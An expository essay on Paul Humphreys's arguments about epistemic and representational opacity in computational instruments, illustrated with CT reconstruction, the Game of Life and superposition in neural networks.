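# Whether Humans Can Understand the Representations That Computational Instruments Use

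## Instruments, computation and the human knower

Scientific instruments let people learn about things they cannot sense, and since the middle of the twentieth century more and more instruments have relied partly on computation. A computational instrument is a device or program that detects or processes information about the world by computing. Examples include a hospital CT scanner, which calculates a picture of the inside of a body from X-ray measurements, and a trained neural network, a program that gets its settings from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Any such instrument has to hold its information in some form, and that form need not match any idea a person has.

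Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a philosopher of science at the University of Virginia, argued that philosophers have three options if scientists come to depend on machines whose representations people cannot understand. They can try to expand the range of representations available to humans, accept limits to human understanding, or take seriously the idea that a state may carry information about the world without consisting of concepts.

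Humphreys was more optimistic at first. According to Thagard's review of his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, he held that computers extend human calculation the way instruments extend human observation. This comparison fits some instruments better than others.

### From the telescope to the image classifier

An optical telescope pointed at Saturn passes light from the planet through glass to the observer's eye. In a chapter of Durán and Arnold's *Computer Simulations and the Changing Face of Scientific Experimentation* (2013), Humphreys calls this a non-computational instrument, meaning that it takes in a physical process, acts on it causally and puts out another physical process, with no computation at any step. The observer still has to infer that the rings belong to Saturn and not to the lens. Humphreys calls reasoning from data back to their source in this way an inverse inference.

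Radio telescopes detect waves that people cannot see. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio dishes around the world that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow, also needs computation to produce any image at all. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) explain in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that each pair of dishes supplies one sample of the source's Fourier transform, which describes the picture as a sum of waves of different spacings and directions. A few dishes leave most of those waves unmeasured, and many very different images fit the samples that remain. Algorithms select one by adding assumptions, for instance about how smooth the image should be, and people see only the finished picture. Doboszewski and Elder report that some astronomers count the algorithms as part of the telescope.

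A CT scanner makes the computation easier to follow. X-rays cross the body in a plane and lose intensity according to the density of what they pass through. If a ray sets out with intensity I₀ and arrives with intensity I, then ln(I₀/I) equals the total attenuation along its path. One ray gives a total and no clue to where along the path the dense material lies. Many rays at different angles do give one. Suppose a slice of the body had only four squares, with attenuations a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and four rays gave these totals:

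a + b = 3, c + d = 7, a + c = 4, b + c = 5.

Only a = 1, b = 2, c = 3, d = 4 fits. Godfrey Hounsfield, who built the first CT scanner at EMI in the 1970s, solved for the unknowns in roughly this way. Real measurements are noisy and very numerous, which makes the direct solution unstable and slow. Later scanners therefore mostly spread each ray's total back along its path, from each angle, and use a filter to remove the blur.

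Humphreys used the scanner as his example of a causal-computational instrument, in which physical input and calculation both matter to what the output means. Before reconstruction, the measurements form a sinogram, a plot of the intensity at each detector against the angle of the X-ray source, which patients never see. Hardly anyone can recognise anything in a sinogram, but a mathematical transformation turns the same data into an image of a skull. In his chapter in Durán and Arnold's volume, Humphreys argues that the scanner produces this image because its designers had human viewers in mind; the sinogram is at least as useful to a computer.

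An image classifier, a neural network trained to sort scans into "cancer" and "no cancer", can then label the finished scan. A doctor sees the scan that goes in and the label that comes out. In this case, unlike the earlier ones in this series, computation supplies the grounds for the sorting as well as the sorting itself. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, contrasts this with older practice in psychiatry, where specialists chose the quantities that a program should extract from brain images, such as the thickness of the cortex. A network trained on raw pixels constructs its own quantities. They may have no clear meaning for the specialist, and they may be the wrong ones, because a network can score well by using non-medical information accidentally left in the images.

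### Representation, pattern, concept

A nurse's temperature chart can illustrate three terms that the rest of the discussion depends on: representation, pattern and concept. The chart is a representation, a structure that stands for something else (here, the patient's temperature over a week) and that the staff use in its place. If the line spikes every 48 hours, that regularity is a pattern, and it is in the data whether or not anyone notices it. A doctor who recognizes the spikes as "tertian fever", which is typical of some kinds of malaria, has a concept and can use it to pick out the same property in another patient.

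Humphreys used "concept" broadly, for a representation of a property in words, in a graph or in some other form. A doctor who had no name for a particular fever, but kept a sketch of its typical temperature curve and compared new charts with it, would have a concept of that fever in this sense. So a person can have a concept without having a word for it. A device can also react to a pattern that nobody has a concept of, and a neural network is such a device.

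### What a neural network does

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. The first layer takes in numbers that describe the input; for an image, these are the brightness values of its pixels. Each later unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

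Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and a is the unit's activation, the number it produces for this input. A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a score for "cancer". Many image classifiers apply the same small set of weights to each patch of an image, which produces a map of how strongly each patch matches them.

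Before training, the weights are random and the network's answers are useless. Training consists of showing the network an example with a known answer, measuring the error, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Suppose a single unit has inputs 0.5 and 1.0, weights 0.4 and 0.2, and no constant term. Its activation is 0.5 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the right answer is 1, the squared error is 0.36. Calculus gives the error's rate of change as −0.6 for the first weight and −1.2 for the second, so raising either weight reduces the error, and raising the second reduces it more. Raising each weight by a tenth of the size of its rate makes them 0.46 and 0.32. The activation becomes 0.55 and the squared error drops to about 0.20.

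Training a large network repeats this step many times, adjusting millions of weights or far more. Engineers choose the network's layout, the examples and the measure of error, but nobody chooses what a unit in the middle layers will respond to. Its weights result from many small corrections. A property of the input often corresponds to activity spread over many units rather than to a single unit.

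### Opacity and the knower

Humphreys's best-known contribution to this subject is two definitions, which he stated in full in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), a reply to two critics of the philosophy of simulation. A process is epistemically opaque to a knower X at a time t when X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of it, roughly every element that matters for trusting the result. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of these elements. Humphreys's 2004 book had used a single term for both.

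Both definitions make opacity relative to X, so anyone asking whether a program is opaque must specify to whom. A CT scanner is opaque to most patients and much less so to the physicist who maintains it. Doboszewski and Elder note that some systems are opaque to outsiders only because a company keeps them secret, and that others are opaque to people who lack the training. Disclosure and training can remedy these cases, so complexity that no user can overcome is the better candidate for essential opacity. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to large language models, the networks behind chatbots, because neither their users nor their engineers can survey the steps to an output as it appears. When a reader asked whether refrigerators and phones were also opaque in this sense, Schliesser replied that it depends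 on who the responsible agent is.

Relevance also varies with the knower. One reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds trivial. A critic could therefore argue that if the individual multiplications in a simulation do not matter for trusting it, just as individual pen strokes do not matter for trusting a sum, a person could know everything relevant without following them all. Humphreys let the standard of relevance depend on the kind of process, so the definitions alone do not decide such cases.

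The stronger definition also requires impossibility, but the evidence for it is that, in practice, computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. The philosopher Manfred Stöckler had objected that people could in principle work out anything in a simulation without a computer. Humphreys called this "a philosophical fantasy". A being with the time and patience to do it would be a different X. That answer seems fair if the question is what human scientists can know, which is what he meant to ask. But it makes essential opacity depend on human lifespans and attention as much as on any barrier to thought.

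Humphreys attributes the opacity of large simulations to the parts of the process that no human being has examined. He grants that large research teams present a similar problem, since no member of a big collaboration understands all of its work. But a team can divide a long proof among its members so that somebody has checked each part.

### Sharing science with machines

Humphreys distinguishes two scenarios. In the hybrid scenario, machines do at least part of the science and people have to deal with the results, so designers must fit the representations to human abilities as well as to the machine. The skull image is a product of that compromise. In the automated scenario, machines do all of the science, so the representations don't have to suit human readers. He thought the automated scenario was more philosophically interesting but limited his 2009 argument to the hybrid one, which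 he expected to still describe science in the near term.

The hybrid scenario gives rise to what Humphreys called the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. Philosophers since Locke and Kant had asked how humans can know the world, but the ideas, theories and diagrams that stood between the two suited human minds, and what a computational method puts in their place may not. In Ratti's reading, people in the hybrid scenario translate the relevant parts of a machine's procedures and outputs into the terms of their own discipline, and the predicament becomes serious where the translation fails. Humphreys touched on the most serious version in a footnote, remarking that categories might be alien to humans and that how far people could understand them was then an open challenge. In later work, Ratti reports, he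 raised the possibility that the internal representations of neural networks refer to aspects of the world that people are not used to and may be unable to interpret.

### The dispute over novelty

The critics Humphreys was replying to, Frigg and Reiss, thought that philosophers had exaggerated the novelty of computer simulation. In *The Philosophy of Simulation* (2009), they agree that simulation is an important addition to science but argue that it raises "few if any new philosophical problems". They take the claims of novelty one at a time and find the same thing elsewhere. If simulations create a parallel world that scientists study in place of the real one, so do experiments on laboratory mice when the aim is to learn about people. Simulations may mix theory with approximations and convenient falsehoods, but modellers with pencil and paper have always done the same.

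Their most instructive example is a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in the middle. A physicist can solve the equation of motion on paper when the hinge is locked, but only a computer can calculate the motion when it is released. The symbols still mean the same things, with α as the angle at the hinge and x as the position of the bob. If a mathematician found an exact solution, nobody would have to rethink how the equation relates to the world.

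Humphreys replies that applying a theory takes more than saying what its symbols mean. Someone has to connect it to data, and in a simulation a physical machine does this over time, through steps that people cannot inspect. An exact solution would remove this opacity and so change how the theory relates to the data. He also argues that philosophers cannot ignore how long the machine takes, as Frigg and Reiss do when they imagine a computer that calculates every state "in no time at all", because a weather model that needed a million years to run would be useless for prediction. His main complaint is that his critics never mention epistemic opacity, which was central to his case.

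Frigg and Reiss seem to be right that the meaning of α does not change in the pendulum example, and Humphreys does not really contest this. He is right that a person's grounds for trusting the answer have changed. Frigg and Reiss also concede that the source of a failure can be harder to find in a simulation. If a model that people can solve exactly does not match the data, its assumptions are wrong, unless someone made a mistake in the working. When a simulation fails, the fault may lie in the assumptions or in the calculation, and there may be no way to test the two separately. They regard this as a new case of the old problem of testing several hypotheses at once.

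According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, philosophers who approached simulation through the study of models formed an early consensus that it held little novelty, and others responded by stressing its likeness to experiment. Neural networks have revived the dispute. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that the principles entitling scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new.

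### Following a process and grasping a representation

The word "opaque" is often used both for a process that people cannot follow and for states whose meaning they cannot grasp. The hinged pendulum is a good test case because only the first applies. A person cannot follow the millions of numerical steps, but can easily grasp what the states stand for, because a physicist decided what α would mean before the computer started. The sinogram is nearly the reverse. Making it involves little more than recording intensities at known angles, and anyone can inspect every point on it, but a viewer without the right training or the right transformation cannot tell that it represents a skull.

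Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, named the second condition representational opacity. It occurs when people cannot tell what a representation stands for, even if they can inspect it. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) makes a related proposal about a vicious circle that can arise when scientists explore a field with little theory to guide them. To translate a model's output into scientific concepts, they need assumptions about the subject they are using the model to understand.

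Frigg and Reiss's example offers no reassurance on this second point, because it depends on someone having assigned the meanings beforehand. Humphreys had already pointed out that in agent-based simulations, where many simple simulated individuals interact, large-scale patterns can emerge that nobody wrote into the program, and scientists must introduce new descriptions to capture them. A trained network goes further, since nobody assigned meanings even to its inner units. An engineer can print out every weight and activation, check any of the sums by hand, and still not know what a given activation stands for, and checking the sums faster would not help.

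## Humphreys's argument, premise by premise

An engineer who cannot say what an activation stands for may just need more time or a better idea. Humphreys thought the problem might last longer than that. He gave his reasons in *Network Epistemology* (2009), a paper that compares knowledge in computer networks with knowledge in human communities, and he kept returning to the subject until 2021. The argument has four steps:

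1. An instrument can isolate a property without needing a concept of it.
2. The representation that is most efficient for a computer often differs from the one that is easiest for a person.
3. People have one cognitive architecture, which evolution shaped, so they cannot always recast a machine's output to suit it.
4. Some patterns that machines detect may therefore use representations that people cannot intuitively grasp.

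The argument depends mostly on the inference marked by "so" in step 3. We can easily accept that instruments lack concepts and that computers and people need different formats, but it is much harder to show that some machine output cannot be converted into a form people can use.

The conclusion can also be read in two ways. Let M be the set of patterns that machines can represent, and H(t) the set of patterns that people can grasp at time t. On the modest reading, M contains a pattern that is outside H(t) now. On the strong reading, M contains a pattern that is outside H(t) for every future t, whatever people learn or build. Getting from the modest reading to the strong one requires an extra premise about how far H(t) can grow.

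### Instruments without concepts

Suppose a machine sorts American coins by rolling them along a rail with slots of increasing width. Each coin drops through the first slot that is wide enough, so the dimes end up in one box and the quarters in another. The machine has no concept of a quarter or of money.

A critic could reply that the concept is still involved, because the engineer who cut the slots had it. That seems right for coin sorters, but the reply doesn't work for a trained network, because nobody chose what its inner units would respond to.

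It is harder to say which property the machine isolates. A steel washer of the right size lands in the box with the quarters, so the machine responds to diameter rather than to being a quarter. People can work this out because they have both concepts and can try a washer. If a network responded to a property that nobody had a concept of, nobody would know what to test it with. The premise therefore holds if it claims only that instruments can respond to properties without having concepts. We would need further evidence to say that a given instrument has isolated one particular unnamed property.

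A coin sorter lacks the concept of a quarter, even in Humphreys's broad sense of "concept," because it has no internal state that stands for quarters. A network, however, might have such a state for the property it detects. One could then say that the network has a concept people lack, or that it carries information about the property without having any concept of it. *Network Epistemology* offers an attitude to match each description: people can try to learn the machine's concepts, or they can admit that some content is non-conceptual.

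For some time, the intermediate states of instruments have not had to be in a form people can understand. In his reply to Frigg and Reiss, Humphreys points out that radio telescopes and scanning tunnelling microscopes, which map a surface by measuring tiny electric currents, pass their output to other instruments before anyone sees it. He adds that philosophers have long debated whether users must know what happens in between to know that the display shows something real. If they need not, an instrument can be a source of knowledge even though some of its states mean nothing to its users.

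### What suits a computer and what suits a person

A route-finding program can store a city as a table of junctions, with coordinates and the travel time along each street. A computer can quickly search the table even if it has a million rows, but a driver cannot use it and wants a map instead. A short program can draw that map from the table, because the two hold the same information. So a difference in format, the only difference claimed in step 2, does not show that a machine's representation has any content that people could not have.

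In Humphreys's example from chemistry, the version that people find easy is also less accurate. Chemists want to know the energy levels of molecules, but Humphreys wrote in 2009 that calculating them directly from quantum mechanics was impossible for all but the smallest molecules. Chemists have two simple models of how atoms bond. In the valence bond model, pairs of electrons link neighbouring atoms, and in the molecular orbital model, electrons spread over the whole molecule. According to Humphreys, neither gives accurate predictions even for hydrogen, so chemists add dozens of extra terms and choose their approximations partly by what a computer can handle.

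Going back to the simple picture of a bond loses accuracy, whereas changing the format of the map did not. The whole expression is too long to take in at once, but a chemist put each of those terms in and can say what it corrects, so no part of the expression is foreign.

A different piece of Humphreys's work shows how loosely a formal structure can be tied to any concept. Stepney, Welch and colleagues (2010), in *Proceedings of the 2010 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and Simulation*, printed the extended abstract of his keynote on what he called computational templates. A computational template is a piece of mathematics that someone can actually solve, with its original subject matter removed. One of his examples is the pair of Lotka–Volterra equations:

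dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = exy − cy

In ecology, x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. Prey multiply on their own and die when they meet predators, while predators multiply by eating prey and otherwise die off. Political scientists have used the same equations for arms races between nations, and a reader can't tell from the symbols alone which subject the equations describe.

Humphreys wanted to explain why the same mathematics works in such different fields. He was not discussing foreign representations, but his point applies to them too. If someone found this structure in the workings of a trained model, they could not tell from the equations alone whether the model was tracking rabbits or missiles. They would also need to know how the structure connects to the data.

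### The interface problem

The interface problem arises only in the hybrid scenario. When a machine and a person need different formats, someone has to find a way to convert between them. Designers have to make most of the compromises on the machine's side, because engineers can redesign the machine but can do very little about human eyesight or working memory.

Humphreys treats the human side as given for an evolutionary reason. His 2009 essay *Thinking Outside the Brain* starts from the egocentric predicament, the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry's term for the claim that each person can know the world only from their own perspective. Humphreys extends this claim to the species. People seem able to know the world only from a human perspective, which is "fixed in part by our peculiar evolutionary history". He calls this the anthropocentric predicament, a name he also gave that year to the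 problem of evaluating methods that exceed human abilities.

Humphreys argues against treating the limits set by evolution as permanent. He groups this predicament with Perry's and with linguistic determinism, the view that the limits of language are the limits of thought, and then says that developments in science will make much of this pessimism irrelevant. He also says that evolution fixes the human perspective only "in part".

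A single cognitive architecture does not seem to imply that some machine output will never have a usable translation, because architecture limits what people can represent without determining it in advance.

People in the Middle Ages had much the same brains as people today, but most of them did not use negative numbers, which schoolchildren now learn. People can therefore gain new concepts while the brain's architecture stays much the same. To establish a real limit on human understanding, Humphreys would need a more specific claim, perhaps that people can hold only a few items in mind at once and that some patterns do not break down into parts small enough to fit.

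How strict the limit is also depends on what kind of human knower we assume. Humphreys compares this choice to the one behavioural economists made when they replaced perfectly rational agents with more realistic ones. He thinks philosophers of science likewise have to decide how far they may idealize the knower. A person with a notebook, a good teacher and ten years can grasp more than the same person can at a glance, and a research community can grasp still more. Step 3 looks most plausible when applied to what one person can grasp at a glance.

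Engineers know how to convert a CT scanner's sinogram into a form people can understand. The representations in neural networks are harder to convert. Ratti reports that Humphreys, in a 2021 chapter on epistemic opacity and inaccessibility, calls them implicit, meaning that people need inferences or transformations to find out what they refer to. Humphreys complains that often "the methods for making the required inferences are unknown". This describes the current state of research and leaves open whether such methods exist and whether someone will find them.

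The difficulty of finding some conversions may have little to do with the human brain. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* describes a vicious circle in which people cannot translate a model's output because they lack a theory of its subject. According to the abstract, the usual techniques for explaining AI models are not well suited to this difficulty. A better theory of the subject could remove it, in which case the interface problem would be serious but not permanent.

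### Patterns nobody has named

Humphreys's main example comes from agent-based models. Their output can show patterns for which people may lack predicates, which are expressions that ascribe a property to something.

Humphreys introduces the problem with an example borrowed from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer tracks every molecule in a glass of water and prints the results. The printout would be enormous, and nothing in it would be labelled "turbulence" or "temperature". Physicists could still look for these because they already have the concepts from other theories. But Humphreys argues that some agent-based models produce a large-scale feature that no earlier theory describes, so nobody knows to look for it.

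The Game of Life, which Humphreys mentions in a footnote, is a small example. It is closely related to agent-based models and runs on a grid of squares, each either live or dead. A live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead square with exactly three comes to life. Every other square is dead at the next step. One arrangement of five live squares, which players call a glider, reappears every four steps, shifted one square diagonally. The rules contain no terms for gliders or motion, so people had to watch the game and then invent the word.

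That is a case of lacking a predicate, and the remedy was to invent one. Humphreys may have seen this. He lists four common features of agent-based models: large-scale features emerge, they would not appear without running the simulation, people must introduce new descriptions to capture them, and the details of the process are inaccessible. He then says that traditional modelling methods do not address three of these, but he leaves the need for new descriptions out of the three.

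The glider is also easy for people to see, and the argument depends on patterns that are not. Suppose someone picks forty squares scattered over the grid and calls a board "odd" if an odd number of them are live. Changing any one of the forty changes the answer, and looking at only thirty-nine of them gives no clue to it. A program can sort boards into odd and even instantly. A person can't tell whether a board is odd at a glance, but can find out by counting the live squares among the forty.

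On Humphreys's broad usage, that person has a concept of oddness, because the written rule represents the property, but lacks an intuitive grasp of it. So step 4 is true, but it is a weak claim, since it says only that people cannot *intuitively* grasp some patterns. The troubling cases would be rules that involve millions of squares and have no short statement. People could keep such a rule in a file and have a computer apply it. An optimist and a pessimist about human understanding would probably disagree mainly about whether those people would then have the concept or just own a machine that responds to the property.

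Not all emergent patterns are like this. Another example in Stepney and colleagues' volume is a network that grows one node at a time, where each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. If three nodes have one, one and two links, the new node links to them with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½. As the network grows, a few nodes become hubs with a very large number of links, and the number of links per node follows a power law. If the links form at random instead, the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, in which such hubs are extremely rare. Hubs are not part of either rule, but researchers can derive the overall pattern on paper from a couple of assumptions.

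Other models allow no such derivation. Humphreys describes simulated agents searching a fitness landscape, a surface whose height shows how well each possible option does. Running the model produces its future states, but the whole system has no equation to which a mathematician could apply some outside method. People therefore have to run the model to find out what it does. Afterward, they can study the result and name what they find, as they did with the glider.

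With neural networks, there is a prior question about whether the inner states represent anything. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes doubts, based on the networks' internal structure, about whether they function as scientific representations, which entitle scientists to draw conclusions about the thing modelled. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that deep learning models represent their targets, but that in general there is no good reason to expect their parts to carry separate meanings.

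If that is right, a researcher who cannot find a word for what one unit stands for may not have found an alien concept. The unit may stand for nothing on its own, much as the letter "r" stands for nothing in "rabbit". Step 4 would then have to be about the state of the whole network, or a large part of it, and evidence about single units would do little to support or undermine it.

### Unfamiliar or unknowable

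Humphreys's view changed more in subject than in strength. His 2004 book was about following a process, but by 2009 he was also writing about patterns that people might lack predicates for. The lack of a predicate supports only the claim that some patterns are unfamiliar now.

His reply to Frigg and Reiss from that year does contain a claim of impossibility, in the definition of essential epistemic opacity, but the claim is that a person cannot know the elements of a *process*. The hinged pendulum shows that it would be a mistake to apply the word "impossible" to representations as well.

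In *Conceptual Sea Changes*, Humphreys (2010) argued that the spread of computational methods significantly changes science's conceptual and representational resources, and that many traditional philosophical positions are badly equipped to deal with this change. If anything, this favours the modest reading, because resources that have just changed can presumably change again.

According to Ratti, Humphreys considered calling computational science a new "style of reasoning" in a 2011 chapter, using a phrase borrowed from the historian Alistair Crombie and the philosopher Ian Hacking. He dropped the phrase because "reasoning" sounded too human. By 2020 he was writing about styles of representation and asking whether automated science has distinctive ones.

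Humphreys considered permanent limits in his 2017 paper with Rafael Alvarado. According to its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, the paper covers the economic and cultural effects of big data as well as science. Alvarado and Humphreys say that opaque representations have features that "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", then ask whether some of these representations are "permanently unknowable".

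They leave it as a question, and the sentence before it gives little reason to answer yes. A representation that matches no *familiar* concept may still match one that people could learn, and a representation that matches no *linguistic* concept may still match a graph or a diagram, which Humphreys would count as a concept. Only someone who accepted linguistic determinism could infer directly that people can't think of something because they have no word for it, and linguistic determinism was one of the views he had expected science to make irrelevant.

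Humphreys comes closest to the strong claim in his 2020 chapter, *Why Automated Science Should Be Cautiously Welcomed*. There he suggests that a network's internal representations may refer to aspects of reality "to which humans are not accustomed, and perhaps not even able to interpret" (quoted in Ratti). The modest claim is that humans are not accustomed to these aspects, and the strong claim, which he qualifies with "perhaps", is that humans cannot interpret them.

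Readers have disagreed about how optimistic the chapter is. Bertolaso and Sterpetti, in *Introduction. Human Perspectives on the Quest for Knowledge*, call it moderately optimistic about what automated methods can do for science. Ratti, who thinks human choices keep scientists in partial control, calls Humphreys's position pessimistic. Both descriptions may be fair, since one can expect machines to advance scientific knowledge while people understand less of it.

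Bertolaso and Sterpetti also mention that Humphreys compares the internal representations of networks with the problem of scientific realism. They do not explain the comparison, but presumably the question is whether a network's success is a reason to think that its internal states refer to something real. Scientific realists similarly take the success of a theory about electrons as a reason to believe in electrons, while critics answer that successful past theories referred to things that do not exist. If a network's internal states don't refer to anything real, the network may have no foreign concept that people fail to understand.

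Humphreys describes the machine's side most fully in his 2021 chapter. Ratti says that the chapter sketches a notion of "machine knowledge", meaning what can be known from a machine's point of view, and applies representational opacity both to what a network's states mean and to how the network builds them. Humphreys is less convincing about how the states are built. He says that people do not know the relevant details of the algorithm that updates a network in training, but engineers write that algorithm and can state it exactly, though they usually cannot explain why a long run of updates ends in one set of weights and not another.

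On the meaning of the states, the chapter's claim that the methods of inference are unknown again supports only the modest reading. None of these passages contains the claim that some machine representations are permanently unknowable. From 2017 on, Humphreys treated that as an open possibility, but his 2009 premises are too weak to prove it.

### Three responses

The modest claim is enough to cause trouble for scientists. The philosopher Boge describes a gap between scientific success and human understanding, which he calls the "Actually Smart Hans Problem" after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. He quotes a 2020 comment on AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, by a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game. The staff member wrote that AlphaFold had improved people's ability to predict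 a protein's structure from its sequence but had not directly increased their understanding of how the two are related.

One of the three responses to such a breach would be to expand human representations, using training, new notations or new displays until people can use the machine's representations as concepts of their own. Another would be to accept limits and rely on some representations without understanding them. The third would be to admit non-conceptual content, which means granting that a machine's state can be informative even if the machine has no concepts.

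*Network Epistemology* leaves out the response of accepting limits, so the case for it draws on other texts. In his reply to Frigg and Reiss, Humphreys asks whether there are things people cannot know and whether they can identify them. He calls this a genuine philosophical problem that computational science has transformed, and notes that Kant had already given an answer to it. The question he and Alvarado asked in 2017 raises the same worry about representations.

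Which response makes sense depends partly on whether the patterns are unfamiliar or unknowable. People can hope to learn patterns that are only unfamiliar, so accepting limits there would be premature, but training won't help with any that are permanently unknowable. Admitting non-conceptual content is compatible with either possibility, because a machine's state can convey something whether or not anyone ever learns to put it into a concept.

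## How a trained model can hold a pattern people have no word for

A neural network holds information about an input in its activations, and it can do so in more than one way. The simplest is to give each property its own unit, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a local representation. A car's dashboard works this way. One light means low oil, another means an open door, and anyone with the manual can read them one at a time. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things.

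Sharing units lets a network apply what it learns about one thing to similar things. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the weights on the connections from the units active for chimpanzees. Gorillas activate many of the same units, so the network will now be more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. The same effect is a nuisance between unrelated things, and Hinton and colleagues call it interference. They also concede that a local scheme makes it easier for the people who built a network to know what its parts stand for.

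A distributed representation can still be easy to read. Suppose a network has to represent four colours and four shapes. A local scheme, with one unit for each coloured shape, needs sixteen units. A scheme with one unit for each colour and one for each shape needs eight. It spreads "green square" over two units, but each unit still has a plain meaning. A scheme that numbers the sixteen combinations in binary needs only four units, but none of them means "green" or "square". In the informal note *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, Olah (2023) calls the eight-unit strategy composition and the four-unit strategy superposition. Superposition, which means storing more features than there are units, causes most of the trouble for human readers.

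### Three features in two units

Say that an image classifier has only two units available for three features: wheels (feature 1), feathers (feature 2) and handwriting (feature 3). It could store them as these pairs of activations:

feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is the first unit's output when only that feature is present, at full strength, and the second number is the second unit's output. Both outputs can be negative. Drawn as arrows, the pairs have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. The dot product of two pairs, found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results, measures how much the two features interfere. For features 1 and 2 it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other two combinations also give −0.5. A dot product of zero would mean no interference, but that requires arrows at right angles,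 and three arrows on a flat page can't all be at right angles to one another, so at least two of the features must interfere.

Suppose a researcher looks only at the first unit and sees −0.5. The image may contain feathers or handwriting, and the researcher can't tell which without checking the second unit, whose value is 0.87 for one and −0.87 for the other.

The next layer can recover the features by taking the dot product of the two activations with each arrow and setting negative results to zero. If only feathers are present, the dot products are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which become the correct values of 0, 1 and 0. If wheels and feathers are both present, their pairs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the layer recovers 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half strength. If all three features are present, the pairs add up to (0, 0), so the activations are the same as for an image with none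 of them.

This arrangement works well if the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 5 percent of images, independently of the others, exactly two occur together in about 0.7 percent of images, and all three in one image in 8,000. The average squared error, summed over the three features, is then about 0.004. If the network instead gave two features a unit each and made the best constant guess about the third, the error would be about 0.048, twelve times as large. But if each feature is present in half of all images, the first arrangement has an error of 0.56 and the second 0.25, so the network does better to drop one feature.

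Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress lists of made-up features into fewer units and then reconstruct the lists. When the features were common, the networks kept the most important ones and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store extra ones at an angle to each other. Five equally important features in two units formed a regular pentagon, and for three the best arrangement is the triangle above. Networks without the step that turns negative results into zero never stored extra features this way.

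*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) links superposition to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements when most of the signal is zero. The four-square CT slice described earlier needed four ray totals because any square might have been dense. If the operator knew that only one square contained anything, three well-chosen rays would be enough.

Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their results carry over to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. Such a model has one arrow for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it can have more than fifty thousand arrows in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between arrows was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. Arrows in random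 directions would also average 1/m, so this finding is better evidence that the models use many overlapping arrows than that training arranges them well.

Tokens are also the features that people already have a list of names for. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on names. If feature 3 were a mixture of textures that nobody had ever noticed, and it helped reduce the error, training would store it the same way it stores handwriting.

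### Four kinds of inaccessibility

People may fail to read a stored feature for quite different reasons, and better decoding would help with some much more than others.

One way is through an unfamiliar basis, in which the units divide up the information in a way nobody would have chosen. Suppose one unit in a weather model holds temperature plus humidity and another holds temperature minus humidity. Readings of 90 and −50 look meaningless, but half their sum is a temperature of 20 and half their difference is a humidity of 70. For the arrows that stand for words, Elhage and colleagues point out that an engineer could scramble all the units with an invertible matrix, undo the scrambling in the next set of weights, and have a model that behaves identically. Decoding solves this problem completely, as it does for the sinogram. Superposition is harder because there are more arrows than units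 and someone has to find them, which researchers do with sparse autoencoders. If three features cancel to zero in two units, no decoder can recover them, but neither can the network's later layers if they receive only those two numbers, so the decoder misses nothing that those layers could use.

Size is another reason. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* starts with simple models that people can follow and asks which single change would stop an expert from explaining a model's outputs by inspecting it. One such change is adding enough parts. If a program rates film reviews by weighing words, a person can grasp that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, but not that 40,000 outweighed 20,000 when each has its own weight. Adding units with no assigned meaning doesn't prevent an explanation, because a person can treat such a unit as shorthand, much as "mass" can be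 shorthand for volume times density.

Decoding helps here only by leaving out detail. Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarizing *The Lord of the Rings*, where a shorter summary has to leave more out. Engineers can sometimes remove 95% of a network's weights with little loss, but a network with a million weights would still have 50,000. That is too many for a person to take in at once, which is close to the specific claim about human memory that Humphreys's argument needed. But a person may still be able to inspect the parts one by one.

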